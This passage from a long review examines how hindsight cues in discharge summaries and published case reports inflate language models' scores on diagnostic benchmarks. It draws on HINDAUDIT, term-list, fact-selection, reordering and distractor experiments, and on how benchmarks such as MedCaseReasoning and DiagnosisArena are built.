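The gaps could also arise because some texts name the diagnosis. When the researchers deleted diagnosis terms from all four versions, every score fell by 3 to 5 points and the gaps stayed about the same, at 14.8 and 20.3 points. They deleted the terms rather than replacing them with placeholders, which can also act as clues. Scores probably fell as much for the reconstructions as for the summaries because about a third of the reconstructions also contained such terms, in some cases because the patient had a chronic illness that was already known.

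Changing the prompt had a larger effect. For Qwen2.5-14B, Zhu and colleagues tried a prompt that listed the 50 groups before the case and did not ask the model to act as an emergency physician. Its accuracy fell from 39.3% to 29.1% on the summary, from 45.1% to 26.2% on the discharge history and from 24.4% to 19.1% on the reconstruction. The summary's lead over the reconstruction shrank to 10.0 points and the discharge history's to 7.1, so the size of the gap depends on how well a model handles long text as well as on what the text contains. They tried only one alternative prompt, on one model, so it is unknown how much the gap usually varies with the prompt.

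The word-based classifier is useful because it is crude. It counts words and pairs of words, gives less weight to very common ones, and learns from the training cases which of them go with each diagnosis. Zhu and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each version of the text, and the gaps were 14.9 and 21.9 points, similar to those of the language models. Contamination is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect. A language model's training data might have included a hospital's text, but the classifier learned only from the study's training cases, and none of those patients appeared in the test set.

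The classifier also scored higher than the language models on every version. It was trained on about 22,000 cases from the same hospital, so it could learn how the staff there write and which diagnoses are common, whereas the language models had no examples. In another comparison, a classifier that read only the discharge history was right for 55.9% of patients, compared with 40.0% for one that read all the real examination results from around the time of admission.

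### What a word like "melena" can show

The classifier's weights indicate that the extra information in the summaries is mostly about symptoms. Besides "melena" and "flatus", mentioned earlier, the most heavily weighted words include "black" and "stools" for gastrointestinal bleeding, and "speech", "weakness" and "aphasia" (difficulty with language) for stroke. This explains why deleting the names of diagnoses made so little difference.

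Some of the other words are names of diagnoses that were missing from the researchers' list. The most heavily weighted words for blood clots in the lung include "pe", short for pulmonary embolism, and those for clots in the leg include "dvt", short for deep vein thrombosis. A few texts therefore still state the diagnosis outright, which raises the scores after deletion.

Zhu and colleagues call such words a lexical shortcut, because they let a model answer correctly by matching words instead of reasoning clinically. That fairly describes the classifier, but it is less clearly a criticism of a language model, since a doctor who hears about black, tarry stools also rightly thinks of bleeding straight away. The weights also come from the classifier, and nobody has shown that the language models relied on the same words.

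A reader also can't tell from the word "melena" in the discharge summary when anyone learned of the symptom. The woman may have told the triage nurse about her stools, the emergency doctor may have asked ten minutes later, or perhaps nobody asked until a blood test showed that she was anaemic. She may also have mentioned her stools, her knee and her poor sleep on the first evening, and whoever wrote the summary may have included only the stools because an endoscopy had since found an ulcer. Only in this last case would hindsight have put the word in the summary. The medical term doesn't help to decide, since any clinician might write "melena" for "black stools" without knowing the cause.

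### How much of the gap could be hindsight?

The reconstruction mainly lacks the doctor's history of the present illness, but it has smaller gaps too. Triage nurses record a terser chief complaint than the one in discharge summaries, patients' social history is redacted in the database to protect their privacy, and the researchers left out the list of medicines that staff check on arrival.

All of this probably lowers the arrival score and widens the gap, which is why Zhu and colleagues describe the gap as an upper bound. If a proper bedside history had raised the models' accuracy on arrival from 25% to 35%, hindsight could explain fewer than 5 of the 14 points that the summary added. Nobody has measured what the history would add, so hindsight could account for most of the gap or very little of it.

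The discharge history also often continues past the patient's arrival. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) evaluates a decision-support system on admissions from the same hospital, giving it each patient's history. In 164 of 546 admissions (30%), that history included information about the patient's time in the emergency department, even though the researchers had already excluded histories that disclosed the diagnosis. If a history mentions that a scan showed swollen loops of bowel, that finding came after arrival but isn't hindsight, since any doctor would have recorded it at the time. Such findings may explain some of the discharge history's 5.6-point advantage over the summary.

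Some diagnoses are also impossible to make on arrival. *EarlyDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to check 242,729 diagnoses from emergency visits in MIMIC-IV against the records available when the patient was admitted. The records contained no support for 30.4% of them, for example because the decisive culture result came back later. The hospital had recorded all of these diagnoses for the emergency visit itself. HINDAUDIT takes its correct answers from the end of the whole stay, so its share of diagnoses without early support could well be higher.

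*MTDiag* (2026), another benchmark, tries to avoid this difficulty. For patients admitted to hospital, it keeps only cases in which at least one discharge diagnosis matches one the emergency doctors had already made. The reasoning is that a model which sees only the patient's initial state should not have to find something doctors could discover only after days of tests. The rule makes the test fairer, but it also removes the patients whose first diagnosis was wrong.

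A separate analysis of patients whose emergency doctors first suspected a different disease could help explain the summary's lead. If the lead were largest among these patients, the missing bedside history would be a less convincing explanation, because their doctors had taken a history and still hadn't reached the diagnosis. Later findings or hindsight in the summary would be more likely explanations. Zhu and colleagues don't report such an analysis.

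It is also surprising that the reconstruction did no better than sex and chief complaint alone (25.4% against 25.2%), even though it adds vital signs and past illnesses. This extra information may not help much in choosing among the 50 diagnoses, or the models may have failed to use it. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) tested language models on deciding how urgently a patient needs care, at five points in the conversation between nurse and patient. The models did not improve when given evidence beyond the chief complaint. If the models in HINDAUDIT fixed on the chief complaint in the same way, a better model might get more from the same arrival record and narrow the gap.

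The word-based classifier provides some evidence against this. It cannot fix on a first impression, and it also did slightly worse with the reconstruction (33.1%) than with the chief complaint and sex (35.0%). But a program that counts words makes poor use of numbers such as a pulse of 112, so this result is better evidence about the past illnesses than about the vital signs.

Fuller arrival records seem to help. Li and colleagues trained a small model on emergency records that also contained scan reports, heart tracings and, for some patients, blood results. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false diagnoses, was 0.51 with the full record and 0.34 with only demographic details and the chief complaint. They had not retrained the model for the shorter text, which may exaggerate the difference. Still, HINDAUDIT's gap would probably be narrower if its arrival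 version included the first round of tests.

### When the models can order tests

Zhu and colleagues tried something close to this, with the five language models in the table and the larger Qwen2.5-72B acting as interactive agents. Each agent read the summary, the discharge history or the reconstruction, and could then make up to eight requests for blood tests, a urine test, the first scan report or the physical examination findings from admission. The answers came from the patient's record, and if the hospital had not done a test, the agent was told so.

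The gaps were smaller but did not disappear. The agents averaged 30.7% with the reconstruction, 37.9% with the summary and 43.2% with the discharge history. Their scores were 7.2 points (5.6 to 8.8) higher with the summary than with the reconstruction, and 12.5 points (10.8 to 14.2) higher with the discharge history. Every agent did better with each retrospective text.

Both experiments tested five of the models on the same patients. With the reconstruction, all five scored higher when they could order tests, by 1.5 to 8.9 points. With the summary, being able to order tests lowered four models' scores and raised the fifth's by 1.2 points. The comparison is loose because the prompts differed, but one would expect this pattern if the summary already contained much of what the tests would have revealed. Small models may also lose track of a case during a long exchange, which would explain why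 some scores fell.

The six agents ranked in nearly the same order on the summary and the reconstruction. Zhu and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Only Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-32B changed places, so 14 of the 15 pairs kept their order and tau is (14 − 1)/15, or 0.87. Those two agents were close on both texts, 0.7 points apart on one and 2.6 on the other.

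A developer could therefore still use retrospective cases to choose between agents like these, but not to estimate how often an agent would be right about newly arrived patients. However, the six agents were easy to tell apart, with scores on the summary from 29.4% to 44.6%. It is unknown whether agents of nearly equal strength would keep their order, which matters because developers often compare models that are only a point or two apart.

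### Other diseases and newer models

All of HINDAUDIT's patients came from one US centre and had common conditions. The gap could be larger or smaller at a hospital where doctors write notes differently. It could also differ in journal case reports, whose authors have more time to shape the story than a doctor writing a discharge summary.

According to Zhu and colleagues, a related audit on rare diseases, *Auditing evaluation artifacts and data leakage* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), showed that language models infer the diagnosis from treatments mentioned in retrospective narratives. A treatment can be a stronger clue to a rare disease than to a common one. Doctors give imiglucerase, a replacement enzyme, almost only for Gaucher disease, while they give antibiotics for many infections.

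Mentions of treatment seemed to matter little in HINDAUDIT. When Zhu and colleagues deleted treatment words from the summaries, the classifier's accuracy changed by less than one point. But the instructions for the summaries had already excluded treatments, so there may have been few left to delete. The discharge histories were written without such instructions, and the researchers did not run the same check on them.

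The language models in HINDAUDIT were also small by current standards. Zhu and colleagues ran all of them on their own server to avoid sending patients' records to outside services. Among these models, size made little difference to the summary's lead, which was 14.4 points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 12.4 for the 32-billion-parameter version. No published study seems to have repeated the comparison with one of the most capable models available.

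In *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), a newer model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, gave the right diagnosis in 87.9% of 10,000 cases built from this hospital's discharge summaries. But there were only 19 possible diagnoses, and the model wasn't tested on versions of the same cases limited to what was known on arrival, so the result can't show how much the retrospective text helped.

Li and colleagues tested frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, only on admission-time records, with no retrospective version. They divided the diagnoses directly supported by the record into those the text named and those a reader had to infer. Without extra training or examples, the models found between 37% and 65% of the named diagnoses, but no more than 31% of the inferred ones. A clinician who read the same kind of record found similar shares of each, 45% of the named diagnoses and 48% of the inferred ones.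 The exact figures need some caution, because the paper also reports that GPT-5.5 found 77% of all the supported diagnoses and Claude Opus 4.8 found 83%, and an overall rate can't be higher than the rates for both groups. If the pattern is right, even frontier models depend a good deal on wording, and a retrospective text that supplies the right words would help them too.

The choice of facts also makes a large difference to a frontier model. In *From Hindsight to Foresight*, GPT-5.5 correctly diagnosed 33.1% of 181 written cases after making three requests for information, which gave it about two new facts per case. In another condition, GPT-5.5 first read the complete case, though not the confirmed diagnosis, and picked out the most useful facts. It then diagnosed each case afresh from the same number of these facts and was right in 63.0%. The study used only cases that GPT-5.5 could solve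 when given all the facts, so the difference may be smaller for harder cases.

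## What happens when findings are stripped of prose, reordered or mixed with irrelevant ones?

A discharge summary and an arrival record differ in so many ways that a gap between their scores can't show which difference mattered. Researchers can also change one feature of a single written case and see whether the model still finds the diagnosis. One such edit, deleting the names of diagnoses, lowered every score in HINDAUDIT by 3 to 5 points. Other researchers have turned the prose into a list, changed which findings the model sees and in what order, or added details unrelated to the illness. Such edits usually change not only the hindsight cue but also how much real information the model has, which can lower accuracy by itself.

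### Turning a case into a list of terms

*On the limitations of large language models in clinical diagnosis*, a 2023 preprint revised in 2024, tested GPT-4 on 75 NEJM cases with and without their prose. The researchers kept only the first speaker's account of each patient. A text-mining program searched that account for terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a standard vocabulary of patient abnormalities, and sorted them into those present and those absent. A template then turned the terms into formulaic sentences. One example begins "Three months before admission, the patient presented with Splenomegaly and Cholelithiasis" (an enlarged spleen and gallstones) and later lists shortness of breath among the signs the doctors had excluded.

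In July 2023, GPT-4 listed the confirmed diagnosis for 29 of the 75 narratives and 8 of the term lists. It ranked the diagnosis first for 17.3% of the narratives and 4.0% of the lists. The researchers ran further tests at the end of August, when only a newer version of GPT-4 was available to them. The table shows the number of cases in which GPT-4 listed the confirmed diagnosis.

| Text given to GPT-4 | July 2023 | August 2023 |
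|---|---|---|
| Original narrative | 29 (38.7%) | 16 (21.3%) or 19 (25.3%) |
| Term list, periods of the illness in random order | 8 (10.7%) | Not tested |
| Term list, periods in chronological order | Not tested | 8 (10.7%) |
| Chronological list with details added by hand | Not tested | 10 (13.3%) |

The paper gives 16 correct answers for the August narratives in one passage and 19 in another, so the newer GPT-4 got between 10 and 13 fewer right than the older one on the same text. Removing the prose had lowered the older one's count by 21. Scores on these cases had already varied between studies. In the study by Kanjee and colleagues, whose instructions the researchers reused, GPT-4's list included the right diagnosis for 64% of the same cases. The text in that study ran up to the expert's first reply, so it may have included scans and later findings that the newer experiment left out.

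The term lists leave out evidence as well as style. HPO terms describe abnormalities, so the program could not record a trip abroad, a pet, a medicine started last month or a father who had died of something similar. The terms also include little about timing. A patient whose fever returns every third day may well have malaria, but the list would contain only "Fever". A doctor would want to use that pattern, so if GPT-4 misses the diagnosis without it, the failure doesn't show that GPT-4 had been relying on the author's hindsight.

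The researchers suspected that they had lost essential information, so they went back through all 75 cases by hand and added past illnesses, family history, treatments and any abnormal laboratory results that the program had missed. This raised the number of correct answers from 8 to 10. That was still 6 or 9 fewer than with the original text, a result the researchers describe as substantially worse. However, a difference of 6 cases could be chance, since its 95% confidence interval is about −4 to 20 percentage points if the two sets of answers are treated as independent. The hand-made lists may still lack details such as how long a symptom lasted or how high a result was.

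Changing the wording while keeping every finding is a cleaner way to test the effect of style. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models*, using 512 questions from MedQA, a benchmark drawn from medical licensing exams. They removed the answer options, so the models had to name the diagnosis themselves. In one version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrote each case in a less formal style. In another, a program swapped in abbreviations from real clinical notes, such as "pt" for "patient" and "bld" for "blood". A clinician compared 51 of the rewritten cases with the originals and found the same clinical information in all of them.

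Most of the nine models they tested handled the abbreviations well, and some, including DeepSeek-R1, also handled the rewriting well. Zhu and colleagues made the opposite change, turning terse arrival records into prose, and their models gained only 1.5 points. These results make lost information a more likely explanation than lost prose for most of GPT-4's drop on the term lists. The comparison isn't perfect, because an exam question is a paragraph long and has little story to lose, while many of the NEJM presentations run to a page or more.

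A term list also keeps one of the most important hindsight cues, the author's choice of findings, because the program could only extract what the author had decided to mention. In the earlier calculation, an author's mention of itching multiplied the odds of disease A by six, although the itching itself had no diagnostic value. The HPO term for itching would raise the odds just as much. The excluded findings have the same problem, since the author chose which normal results to report. So the 10.7% that GPT-4 scored on the lists isn't an estimate of its accuracy without hindsight, even though it is much lower than the score on the prose.

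The researchers had a practical reason for preferring the lists. They estimate that writing an NEJM-style narrative from ordinary clinical notes would take many hours, if not days, and privacy rules would stop a hospital from sending it to an outside model. A hospital could extract terms automatically and send those. But a program that read ordinary notes would also extract unrelated complaints, such as an old back injury or a cold last winter. The lists in the experiment came from text that an author had already tidied, so they are probably easier to diagnose from than the ones a hospital would produce.

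Several of the same researchers later gave GPT-4 structured versions of 5,267 published cases of genetic disease. It ranked the right diagnosis first in 19.2% and among the top ten in 32.5%. These cases were much more varied than 75 articles from one journal, but GPT-4 wasn't tested on the original accounts, so the result doesn't show how much removing the prose affected its accuracy. Newer models can do well with a bare list of findings, at least when someone has chosen the right ones.

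### Choosing the findings

*From Hindsight to Foresight* tests the choice of findings directly. It divides each case into an opening presentation and a set of separate facts, such as "unable to bend the last joint of the finger". In the Foresight condition, the model requests one piece of information at a time, and a matching program returns the closest matching fact, if there is one. In the Hindsight condition, the model reads all the facts, but not the confirmed diagnosis, and ranks the six it considers most useful. In both conditions, a fresh call to the model then gives a diagnosis from the presentation and a bulleted list of the facts so far.

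In the comparison mentioned earlier, the model was right in 33.1% of 181 cases after three requests. Many requests returned nothing or a fact the model already had, so it usually gained fewer than three facts. With the same number of selected facts, it was right in 63.0% of cases, and with all three of its highest-ranked facts, it was right in 73.5%. So about 10 points of the 40-point difference between asking and selecting came from the number of facts, and about 30 came from which facts they were and how the model ordered them.

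The main text gives GPT-5.5 as the model in this experiment. The appendices, which describe each step in detail, list DeepSeek V3.2 for the requests, ranking and diagnosis, and GPT-5.5 only for marking the answers. The 33.1%, 63.0% and 73.5% are therefore probably DeepSeek V3.2's scores. On a smaller set of 59 cases that four models all attempted, GPT-5.5's listed scores are 47.5% after three requests and 66.1% with three selected facts. The gap between those two conditions was 18.6 points for GPT-5.5, 20.3 for DeepSeek V3.2, 23.7 for GLM 5.2 and 8.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, though Gemini's could be due to chance.

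In one case, a 22-year-old man had had pain and swelling in his right ring finger for two days. When the model had to request facts, its first three requests revealed that the swelling was getting worse and that the last joint was tender, and it diagnosed an infected joint. When it could see every fact, it ranked two others highest: the finger had caught in another player's jersey, and he couldn't bend the last joint. With those two, it correctly diagnosed a torn tendon.

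A doctor would probably have learned about the jersey by asking the man what had happened, so it isn't a hindsight cue. The model's failure to ask is a weakness in its questioning. But the example also shows how much an author can reveal by choosing which details to include. Without saying anything false, a published report that opened with the jersey would do the hardest part of the diagnosis for the model.

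Sometimes adding one fact is enough to correct the diagnosis. In another case, a 50-year-old man had had a cough for two months, and the model at first attributed it to a problem in his upper airways. He had Valley fever, a fungal infection that people catch from desert dust in the American Southwest. The model got the diagnosis right whenever the researchers added either a pathology report describing the fungus or the fact that he had been hiking near Phoenix. It stayed wrong when they added his normal blood pressure, his occasional drinking or a positive fungal stain. The model had ranked the stain third, but adding it led the model to a different fungus.

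It is less certain how often a single fact corrects a diagnosis. In the 33 cases described earlier, adding the top-ranked fact near the start corrected 48.5% of diagnoses. In a separate run with 114 cases that the model still had wrong after three requests, the same addition corrected 16.7%, compared with 5.3% for a control fact. Both runs show an effect, but the larger one comes from the smaller set of cases.

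The matching program caused some of the Foresight model's trouble. In the finger case, the model requested a blood count and markers of inflammation, and the program returned the patient's blood pressure. To address this, the study replaced free-text requests with a menu of 103 kinds of information. On 120 cases, accuracy after three requests was 31.7% with either method, compared with 75.0% with the selected facts. When using the menu, the model kept choosing items it had already tried, so it obtained even fewer facts than with free-text requests.

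Like an author, the model selects facts after all the results are in. But an author chooses from a patient's whole file, which may hold hundreds of results, while the model chooses from the facts in a case that is already written. Most of the 181 cases come from exam questions or dermatology vignettes, and the rest come from DiagnosisArena, which draws on journal articles. In a case of bird fancier's lung, the model could select the budgerigar because the author included it, but not the sore knee, which the author would have left out. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a second selection on top of the author's.

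Withholding the diagnosis from the model may also have made little difference. From 320 cases, the study kept only those that the model could solve when it read everything, except nine excluded for other reasons. The model had therefore probably worked out the diagnosis by the time it ranked the facts, and it may have chosen facts to fit that diagnosis, much as an author does.

Keeping only solvable cases also makes the gap look larger than it would be in an ordinary benchmark. The selected facts led to 73 more correct diagnoses than the three requests did. If they had made no difference in the 139 excluded cases, the gap across all 320 would have been about 23 points instead of 40. The difference in the excluded cases would probably not have been exactly zero, but a model that fails when given every fact is unlikely to do much better with three of them.

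The gap was smallest for the cases that most resemble published case reports. In the 34 DiagnosisArena cases, accuracy was 14.7% after three requests and 35.3% with three selected facts, compared with 34.7% and 80.6% in the 98 exam cases. The model could solve all of these cases from the full text, so the journal cases apparently need more than three facts, however well chosen. The figures are rough because there were only 34 such cases, but they suggest that the answer to an exam question often depends on one or two details, while the diagnosis in a case report may depend on many.

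In an earlier screen of ten models, the model that chose the facts could use its own diagnosis of the complete case, which put it closer to an author's position. Across 798 pairs of model and case, accuracy was 91.0% with the complete case, 86.5% with the selected facts and 74.2% when the models had to ask for facts. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 96.4%, 88.8% and 75.3%. The gap between asking and selecting was much smaller than in the main experiment, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the models had at least six turns to ask and each model was tested on its own set of cases.

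### Putting the same findings in a different order

*From Hindsight to Foresight* also tried to separate the choice of facts from their order, using 100 of the 181 cases. The model diagnosed each case after the first fact, again after the first two, and so on up to six. The score, which the paper calls AUSC, is the share of those six diagnoses that were right, averaged over all N cases:

AUSC = (1/6N) Σ (z₁ + z₂ + … + z₆)

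Here z₃, for example, is 1 if the diagnosis after three facts was right and 0 if it was wrong, and the sum is over the cases.

| Facts | Order | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Found by asking | As the model found them | 34.3% |
| Found by asking | Most useful first | 43.7% |
| Selected from the complete case | Least useful first | 44.3% |
| Selected from the complete case | Most useful first | 70.3% |

Putting the facts the model had found in order, with the most useful first, raised the score by 9.3 points (95% confidence interval 5.5 to 13.2). Replacing them with the selected facts, in the same kind of order, added another 26.7 points (19.0 to 34.5). Some of the second gain again comes from having more facts, because the selected list always had six, while the model got only about 3.5 different facts on average from six requests in the full set of 181 cases.

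Reversing the order of the selected facts lowered the score by 26.0 points (20.2 to 32.0), mostly because of how the score is calculated. The model gives a diagnosis after each fact, and the score is the share of those diagnoses that are right. Suppose a case has one decisive fact among six, and the model gets the diagnosis as soon as it sees that fact. The case scores 100% if the decisive fact comes first, but only 17% if it comes last, because only the sixth diagnosis is right. The model's final diagnosis is the same in both orders.

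The average is a reasonable measure for a model that receives facts one at a time, since a doctor also wants to reach the diagnosis early. But a model that reads a whole case report at once has the decisive fact in either order, so the question is whether the order changes how it interprets the complete text. Comparing only the answers after the sixth fact would test that more directly.

Order seemed to matter even then in one case. A 44-year-old woman had a long-standing lump on her shin, which was a dermatofibroma, a harmless skin growth. The model's requests produced only three different facts: the lump was on her shin, it didn't hurt, and shaving irritated it. The model never gave the right diagnosis with the facts in that order, but it did when they were reordered. The case's score rose from 0 to 4 out of 6 because the study carried the answer after the third fact forward to the remaining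 steps.

The change could also be chance. In another of the study's experiments, about one answer in ten switched between right and wrong when an identical question was repeated. A random switch at the third fact would change this case's score just as a real effect of order would. Averaging over 100 cases reduces the problem, but it doesn't separate the early answers from the late ones.

Wang and Redelmeier's experiment with GPT-4 provides better evidence about whole texts. Moving one complaint to the opening of a vignette changed how often GPT-4 considered a blood clot in the lung, though the experiment used an old model and a single scenario. The 75 NEJM cases also allow a rough comparison. The researchers gave the periods of each illness to the older GPT-4 in random order and to a newer version in chronological order, and each version found the diagnosis in 8 of the 75 cases. The newer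 version did much worse on the narratives, so chronological order might have helped enough to offset that decline, or it might have made no difference.

Reordering can destroy real information too. A rash suggests a reaction to an antibiotic if it appears two days after the first dose, but not if it appears two days before. If only the order of the sentences conveys this timing, shuffling them removes evidence that the doctor had at the bedside. The term lists avoided this problem because each group of findings kept its own label, such as "three months before admission". A test that shuffled labelled periods, used the same version of a model throughout and included enough cases would show the effect of order more clearly than any of these experiments.

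### Adding details that don't matter

Cai and colleagues tested the effect of adding irrelevant sentences to cases. They cite earlier research which found that less than 20% of the words in a medical conversation are medically significant, whereas MedQA contains only relevant sentences. A model that has learned from such texts could reasonably treat every detail as a clue. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write ten irrelevant sentences for each of the 512 cases and inserted them at random between the original sentences. A clinician checked the additions to 51 cases and judged all of them irrelevant to the diagnosis.

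The effect was largest for Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy fell from 38.87% to 29.49%. This drop of 9.4 percentage points, given as "9.4%" in the paper's abstract, means the model lost nearly a quarter of its correct answers. Cai and colleagues then varied the additions for two of the models.

| Version of the case | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.87% | 40.49% |
| One irrelevant sentence | 35.42% | 38.80% |
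| Five, scattered | 29.23% | 35.68% |
| Ten, scattered | 29.49% | 34.90% |
| Ten, in one block | 32.94% | 36.91% |
| Ten, replaced with blank space | 38.97% | 39.91% |

A single irrelevant sentence lowered Llama's score by 3.5 points, and five lowered it as much as ten. Blank space had almost no effect, so Cai and colleagues attribute the drop to the content of the sentences and not to the extra length. This control is a little weak, because a model may process a run of blanks as far fewer tokens than the sentence it replaces. But ten irrelevant sentences also lowered the score more when they were scattered than when the same ten were in one block, and length can't explain that difference. Perhaps a block of irrelevant text is easier for a model to ignore than irrelevant sentences mixed in with relevant ones.

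The larger models lost less accuracy. Cai and colleagues single out gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1 for their relatively small losses, and MedGemma 27B, which Google trained for medicine, did about as well as DeepSeek-R1. Ten irrelevant sentences might hardly affect today's best models. That would be useful in a clinic, but it wouldn't show that the models can diagnose without hindsight cues, because a model that ignores the added sentences still has all the original ones in their original order, including the textbook phrases and the well-chosen normal results.

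The inserted sentences may also be too easy to ignore. A clinician who already knew the diagnosis judged them irrelevant, and nobody would mistake most small talk for a symptom. Doctors have more trouble with findings that might or might not belong to the illness, such as a slightly raised liver enzyme or a month of poor sleep. An experiment that adds only plainly irrelevant sentences doesn't test whether an AI can work out which of these findings matter.

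Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Inflated Excellence or True Performance?*, added misleading details to cases. Their benchmark, DyReMe, starts from cases in three existing datasets, mostly in Chinese. For each case, a language model looks up a second disease that a doctor might confuse with the right one and works it into the text in one of four ways: the patient suggests the wrong diagnosis, mentions a distracting past illness, repeats misleading information from elsewhere, or describes symptoms that suggest the wrong disease. Another step rewrites the case in the words of a particular kind of patient, who might describe radiating pain as "an electric shock running down my arm".

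The score is the average of top-1, top-3 and top-5 accuracy. GPT-5's score fell from 73.76% on the original cases to 67.67% on the altered ones, and GPT-4o's fell from 72.53% to 64.74%. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, had the largest drop, from 67.85% to 57.86%. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran two older methods that mainly paraphrase a question or add general noise. GPT-5 scored 74.29% with one and 70.73% with the other, so rewording alone lowered its score little. When they left out the misleading details but kept the patients' style of speech, the benchmark became easier, which also suggests that those details caused much of the drop.

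It isn't clear how much of this is due to hindsight. If a patient says "I think I have an adrenal tumour" and the model accepts this wrong suggestion, the model is too easily led, but it might still have diagnosed the original case from sound evidence, without help from the way the case was written. Adding symptoms of a second disease can also change the correct answer, since with enough of them that disease may really be the more likely diagnosis. Three experts rated a sample of the altered cases 3.89 out of 5 for plausibility and clinical relevance, compared with 3.97 for the originals. These ratings suggest that the altered cases were generally of good quality, but not that each one still had a clear answer.

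The two sets of cases may also cover different diseases. Zhang and colleagues report that their method roughly doubled the number of diagnoses in two of the datasets and nearly quadrupled it in the third. If the added diagnoses are correct answers and not only distractors, some of the fall may come from harder diagnoses. The researchers also acknowledge that DyReMe leaves out most of what happens in a real clinic, including test results, scans and follow-up.

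A test can avoid editing an author's text by inventing the whole patient. *ClinDEF* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) first picks a disease from a knowledge graph, a database that links diseases to their symptoms. A language model then uses an encyclopedia entry on the disease to invent a patient who has it. GPT-5 plays the patient and supplies test results, while the model under test asks questions for up to 15 turns before it has to give a diagnosis. On five sets of 300 invented patients, the accuracy of 15 models ranged from 48.27% to 72.87%.

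ClinDEF guards well against contamination because its patients are new, so no model can have memorised them. Its hindsight problem is arguably worse than that of a case report, because the program starts from the diagnosis, as an exam writer does, and gives the patient symptoms taken from descriptions of the disease. The test results also have to fit the diagnosis. A doctor writing a case report is at least restricted to what the patient really had, including findings that don't fit, whereas an invented patient with Wilson's disease may have no findings unrelated to it.

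Tang and colleagues count this clarity as an advantage because missing or ambiguous information can't confuse the results. They also say that real cases remain the gold standard. Clean evidence does make it easier to compare how two models reason. But a model could do well just by knowing which symptoms encyclopedias list under each disease, and those associations are close to the ones that an author's hindsight puts into a case report.

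A researcher with access to the patient's records could restore some of the irrelevant details missing from the case report, such as a sore shoulder, a slightly raised liver enzyme or tests that led nowhere. These details would be as hard to dismiss as they were for the treating doctors, and nobody would have invented them to mislead. They would also make a finding's presence in the text a weaker clue to the diagnosis, because the finding might now be irrelevant. The researcher would need to rewrite the report's polished sentences as well, or a model could learn to tell the original findings from the restored ones.

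## What do builders cut, mask or hold back when they turn a case report into a test?

Most benchmark builders have only the published report, not the patient's records, so they can take material away but can't restore what the author left out. They cut the report off before the diagnosis, hide the name of the disease, drop cases that look too easy, or release the text a piece at a time. These steps work fairly well to stop a model from finding the answer in the text, and some builders also guard against contamination. Builders do much less about which findings the author chose and how strongly the author stressed them.

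### From 98,994 case reports to 14,489 cases

MedCaseReasoning shows the procedure clearly because Wu and colleagues printed the instructions they gave their language models. They started with 98,994 case reports published between January 2005 and April 2025 and kept the 28,313 that contained the word "differential". The word is a rough sign that the author discussed alternative diagnoses, although it also appears in "white cell differential", a routine blood count.

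This filter probably favours reports with strong cues. One of the reports describes a patient whose adult-onset Still's disease, an inflammatory illness, closely resembled Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne infection. The authors argued against the infection because the rash was salmon-coloured and got worse when the fever rose. An author who plans to make that argument has a good reason to describe the rash carefully in the history.

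OpenAI's o4-mini then turned each report into a teaching case modelled on the NEJM conferences. It read the whole report, including the diagnosis, and chose where to end the case. It was told to include only what the doctors knew before they had a working differential, to invent nothing, and to omit wording that "directly states or hints at the final diagnosis". It was also told to keep the report's order and follow its style as closely as possible.

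A rule about wording can remove a phrase like "findings consistent with sarcoidosis", but the author's choice of findings still shapes the case because o4-mini could use only facts from the report. Keeping the report's order and style also preserves much of the author's emphasis. The conversion adds a second selection, because o4-mini chose which details a student would need and, like the author, had access to the diagnosis when choosing.

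In parallel, o4-mini scored the original reports. Wu and colleagues dropped those with a thin case description, fewer than two plausible alternatives or no stated diagnosis, which left 19,428. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each finished case with its source and flagged problems such as invented details or a stated diagnosis. They removed every flagged case, which left 14,489.

Gemini also had to flag cases that gave too little information to reach the right diagnosis. This rule is sensible for an exam, where questions should be answerable. But real patients often arrive with too little information, and the rule removes the cases in which the early facts didn't point to the answer.

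Four board-certified physicians checked 100 of the cases, spending 10 to 20 minutes on each. They found no invented details in 98% of them. In 92%, they agreed that the diagnosis was faithful to the article and that a reader could reasonably infer it from the case. They already knew the diagnosis, so hindsight bias could have made the inference look easier than it was. None of their three questions covered whether the case gave too much away.

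Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some cases still reveal the diagnosis and that others are impossible to solve. The example they print may be one of the impossible ones. A 47-year-old woman has suspicious calcium deposits on a mammogram, a needle biopsy shows a very early breast cancer, and she chooses to have the breast removed. The answer is sebaceous carcinoma, which pathologists recognise by tumour cells resembling those of the skin's oil glands, but the case includes no description of such cells. It also continues to a biopsy and a decision to operate, well past the first differential.

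For the 897 test cases, Wu and colleagues added a requirement that does bear on emphasis. They accepted only reports that o4-mini scored at least 4 out of 5 for needing several clues, where a report in which one clue gave the answer would have scored 1. This should remove the most obvious cues, but a report could still pass with four well-chosen findings that all pointed the same way.

Wu and colleagues' pipeline gives some protection against contamination, because they can rerun it on new reports and about 16% of the current ones appeared after the start of 2024. OpenAI's o3 found the right diagnosis in 47.0% of the test cases on a single attempt, and in 64.5% on at least one of ten attempts. On 302 NEJM conferences, whose case presentations the researchers left unedited, the figures were 43.0% and 62.3%. The researchers take the similarity as a sign that their dataset is a valid open alternative.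 It may well be, but people who knew the diagnosis prepared both sets, so the similar scores are little evidence of how o3 would do with a patient nobody has diagnosed.

### Dropping the easy cases

*DiagnosisArena* starts from 4,175 reports in ten leading journals. The builders removed sections on treatment and prognosis, because a treatment can imply the diagnosis. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then sorted the remaining text into history, physical examination, tests and final diagnosis. It kept the original wording where possible but removed disease names and statements of what the doctors suspected.

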